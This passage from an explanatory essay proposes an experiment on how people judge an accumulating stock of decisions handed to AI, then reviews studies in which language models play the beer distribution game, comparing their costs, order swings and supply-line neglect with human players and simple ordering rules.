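| People aren't interested | All groups do badly, and paying for correct answers helps |
| People have a motive to see more or less delegation | Errors appear in the AI story but not in the library story, and depend on a person's view of AI |
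| People judge the change harmless | The flows and totals groups both answer correctly and are no keener to stop than the headline group |

The totals group can read the answer directly, so a gap between the groups could also come from trouble reading tables. The experimenter can check this by asking the flows group whether the council handed over more decisions in year 4 than it took back. Someone who says yes but thinks the total fell that year has read the table correctly and misjudged the stock. This check matters because many people in the CO2 experiments could state the rule but failed to use it.

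The MIT climate experiments did not settle whether people who misjudge a stock also want weaker action. The answers about stopping would test this. Differences in opinion will probably be small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 45% and 55%, the experimenter needs about 400 people in each group, or 2,400 across the six combinations of three displays and two stories. A sample of that size is feasible, since Yu and colleagues recruited 2,691 people for their three studies.

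An experiment about an invented council can test whether people would make mistakes if they had the figures, but participants may not care much about the council. Cheng and colleagues' tool would allow a more personal test. Half the participants would see how many decisions they had asked AI to make each month, and the other half would see a running total of the same requests. The researchers could then check the next few months of logs to see whether either group asked for fewer. A firm could run the same comparison with its executives, using its own records, after asking them to guess the figures.

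## AI agents given the same games

If people lose track of things that build up slowly, an organisation could have an AI system manage them instead. Researchers have started to test this by having large language models play the beer distribution game. Their studies often mix the question of whether a model manages the supply chain well with the question of whether it plays enough like people to replace human subjects in experiments. A model that played perfectly would manage the supply chain well but could not replace human subjects, because it would not make the mistakes they make.

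### Lower costs than student teams

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, had a separate copy of a model play each of the four roles, and each copy saw only its own stage. Customer demand followed the usual pattern, a single jump from 4 to 8 cases a week. Each model played 30 games of 25 weeks. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions.

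An older model, GPT-4o mini, incurred about twice the students' costs. Newer models that work through a problem in steps before answering did better. GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and those of Qwen-3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, were 77% lower. The best result, with extra information and spending limits, was a cost 80% lower than the students'.

| Model | Average cost | Most expensive game | Standard deviation as a share of average cost |
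|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

The savings are approximate because the results imply different costs for the students. GPT-5 mini's cost of 3,927, at 33% below the students', puts theirs at about 5,900, while the Qwen figures put it at about 6,900. Students are also easy to beat. In Sterman's version of the game, a team that copied every incoming order would pay about $530 over 25 weeks. If Long and colleagues used the same opening stock, delays and costs, the untrained Qwen model's cost was three times that, and the trained model's was almost twice.

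### Why the results varied between games

The rules, customers and instructions were the same in all 30 games, yet GPT-5 mini's most expensive game cost more than twice its average. Such differences between games grow from the retailer to the factory and from week to week, which Long and colleagues call the *agent bullwhip*. The effect appeared even when customers bought 4 cases every week. A real firm runs its supply chain only once, so an average over 30 games is a poor guide to what it would pay.

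The researchers collected 10 or 100 answers for each order and used the most common one, which should have cancelled out random errors, but the orders still varied widely. They conclude that the models had no stable way of ordering, so more answers from the same model could not fix the problem.

A spending cap helped more. The researchers limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and the cost of its worst game by 45%. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a budget limit saved the same model only 3%. A real firm doesn't know total demand in advance, so it would have to guess the cap. It would also need people who could tell when the cap was wrong, and they might lose that skill once they stopped placing orders themselves.

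Training on the game worked best. The researchers ran many simulated games with random demand and adjusted the Qwen model towards orders that led to lower costs. This worked when they trained one shared model on all four roles, but the chain did worse than with no training when they trained a separate model for each role on that role's costs alone.

Giving the models more information had mixed effects. Showing them current customer demand cut every model's costs, by between 7% and 38%. But showing them the beer already on the way, which people tend to neglect, helped little and often made the swings worse. Similarly, Wu and Katok's human players still produced a bullwhip effect when the screen showed the total they had on order.

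### Language models and simple ordering rules

A firm that distrusts its managers' intuition could use an ordinary formula instead of a language model. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with two such formulas in a four-stage supply chain over 12 periods. One formula orders enough to bring stock up to a fixed target. The other sets its target from recent sales, the delivery time and any backlog. The table shows the total cost for the chain.

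| Customer demand per period | Fixed target | Target based on sales | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 296 | 360 | 187 |
| Random, 0 to 4 | 523 | 412 | 340 |
| Random, 0 to 8 | 392 | 265 | 226 |
| Alternating between low and high | 274 | 422 | 439 |
| Random, averaging 4, with varied delays | 322 | 232 | 172 |

The model beat both rules in four scenarios and lost to both when demand switched between low and high every three periods. However, the fixed-target rule was a weak comparison because Wang and colleagues set its target equal to each stage's production capacity, which was 20 units in most scenarios. At a demand of 4 units a period, that covers five periods, although deliveries took only two. A firm using this rule properly would base its target on demand and delivery time.

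The game also lasted only 12 periods. Backlogs in Sterman's games peaked between weeks 20 and 25, so Wang and colleagues' game could have ended before the most expensive part of a swing, although its shorter delays would have made any swings faster.

### Do the models count what is on order?

*AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen-2.5-72B on several inventory problems. All five models produced a bullwhip effect in the beer game, measured as the standard deviation of orders at one stage divided by that at the stage before it. A ratio above 1 means that the swings grew. Gemini had the highest ratios, 19 and 29. Sterman's players would score only about 1.3 to 1.4 on the same measure, but the ratio can become very large when the earlier stage's orders barely vary.

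In a simpler problem, where the player orders once for a single selling period, players tend to order too close to average demand. Gemini was also the only one of the five that avoided this mistake. As with people, doing well on one kind of task was a poor predictor of doing well on another. Seeing other stages' information reduced the swings, with Qwen's two ratios falling from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7.

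A ratio of orders can't show whether a model neglected the supply line. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for this neglect with the regression method researchers use on human players. They told the models the rules, their current position and the goal of minimising cost, but didn't ask them to act like a person. Each team played 32 games of 20 periods, with random customer demand between 0 and 8. The human results in the table come from a 2023 replication at two American universities.

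| Players | Median variance of orders, own information only | Median variance, everyone's inventory visible |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 (reasoning model) | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 |

The benchmark is again the variance of customer demand, about 6.7. Without shared information, the reasoning models had about twice that variance, and people had three to five times as much. The reasoning models also had lower costs than the older models from the same companies. With only their own information, DeepSeek-R1 teams had costs of 487, compared with 751 for DeepSeek-V3 teams.

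Jiang and colleagues write that order variance increased by 74% to 82% along the chain, depending on the model. These figures may instead be the share of links between neighbouring stages where variance rose, because the researchers report them beside a test that counts such links. For DeepSeek-V3, 79 of 96 links would give the paper's figure of 82.3%. On either reading, the bullwhip effect was clear in every team.

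Every team, including those made up only of GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1, also gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock. The paper gives the statistical significance of this result but not the weights, so GPT-5 might neglect the supply line only slightly or as badly as people do. Jiang and colleagues describe the strongest models as converging on a near-optimal strategy, which is hard to reconcile with this neglect. A simple rule that followed recent demand showed no significant sign of either the bullwhip effect or supply-line underweighting.

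When Jiang and colleagues put a reasoning model in charge of one stage above the retailer and left older models in the others, that stage's costs fell but the chain's total cost rose. A firm that upgrades its ordering system could therefore lower its own costs while raising costs for its suppliers and customers.

### Can models stand in for people?

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tested 11 models on nine published management experiments, using instructions close to those given to the human subjects. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama and Qwen, and none was a reasoning model. The models reproduced the direction of many human results, but their answers often had a different spread from people's.

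Two of the 11 models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, reproduced Croson and Donohue's finding that players' orders swing less when they can see everyone's inventory. But Zhang and colleagues required a p-value below 0.01, which none of the human experiments listed by Jiang and colleagues met on its own. The original had a p-value of 0.028 and the two repeats had 0.048 and 0.221, though pooling the repeats might give a stronger result.

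The two studies also had different results for DeepSeek-V3, which did not reproduce the finding in Zhang and colleagues' test but showed a clear effect in Jiang and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues' instructions may explain the difference. When they showed a model everyone's inventory, they also told it to make "globally optimal decisions", a goal they did not mention in the other condition. That goal may be part of the reason the model ordered more steadily.

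Zhang and colleagues cast each model as a manager but asked it to maximise profit, and deliberately avoided hints about human biases. Wang and colleagues came closer to asking a model to play a type of person when, in a second experiment, they told agents to be cautious, neutral or willing to take risks. The variance of the factory's orders was 109 times that of customer demand with neutral agents and 54,216 times with cautious agents. Croson and Donohue's human factories had a ratio of about 9 with the same kind of demand. Changing the described attitude to risk altered the ratio by a factor of about 500, so the size of the swings in such a simulation is weak evidence about how people would behave.

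A language model may make the same error as people without copying human thinking. Jiang and colleagues also trained two programs to play the game that were not language models and had learned nothing from human writing. Both produced a bullwhip effect and underweighted the supply line. The researchers rewarded each stage for its own profit, so the pattern may come partly from stages pursuing their own interests.

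### Answers the models may have read

Textbooks, lecture notes and papers have described the beer game for decades, including its demand pattern, the usual mistakes and the remedy, so a language model's good score may partly reflect recall. The risk is greatest with the usual jump in demand from 4 to 8 cases, because a model trained on descriptions of the game could place orders that assume demand will stay at 8. Random demand removes this advantage, but the best policy for random demand has also been published. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it included these descriptions.

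Recall could also make a model play worse, since most descriptions of the game are about teams that order too much.

But having the right text available doesn't guarantee good play. Wang and colleagues gave a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 access to supply-chain training materials. Its score on a professional exam rose from 56% to 78%, above the 60% pass mark, but its costs in the five game scenarios fell by only 2% to 16%. The trained Qwen model is better evidence of learning, because the researchers trained it on games with random demand and then tested it on the jump to 8.

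None of the five studies included the department store or CO2 tasks, though other researchers may have given them to models. The beer game tests a different error, so it can't show how well a model would do on these tasks. Recall would be an even bigger problem in the store task because the answer is a single number, and a model that says the store is fullest at minute 13 might just be repeating a published answer. A fair test would need new curves that cross at a different minute, and preferably a new story. Success on such a test would matter most for a system that monitors a slow stock and warns people that it is still rising, because that system has to work out the stock from its flows rather than place orders.

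The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, date from August 2025, and companies have released stronger ones since. Long and colleagues found that costs in the game were 70% lower with GPT-5 mini than with GPT-4o mini, so current models may manage the game better than these results suggest. They are less certain to account fully for the supply line, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both underweighted it.
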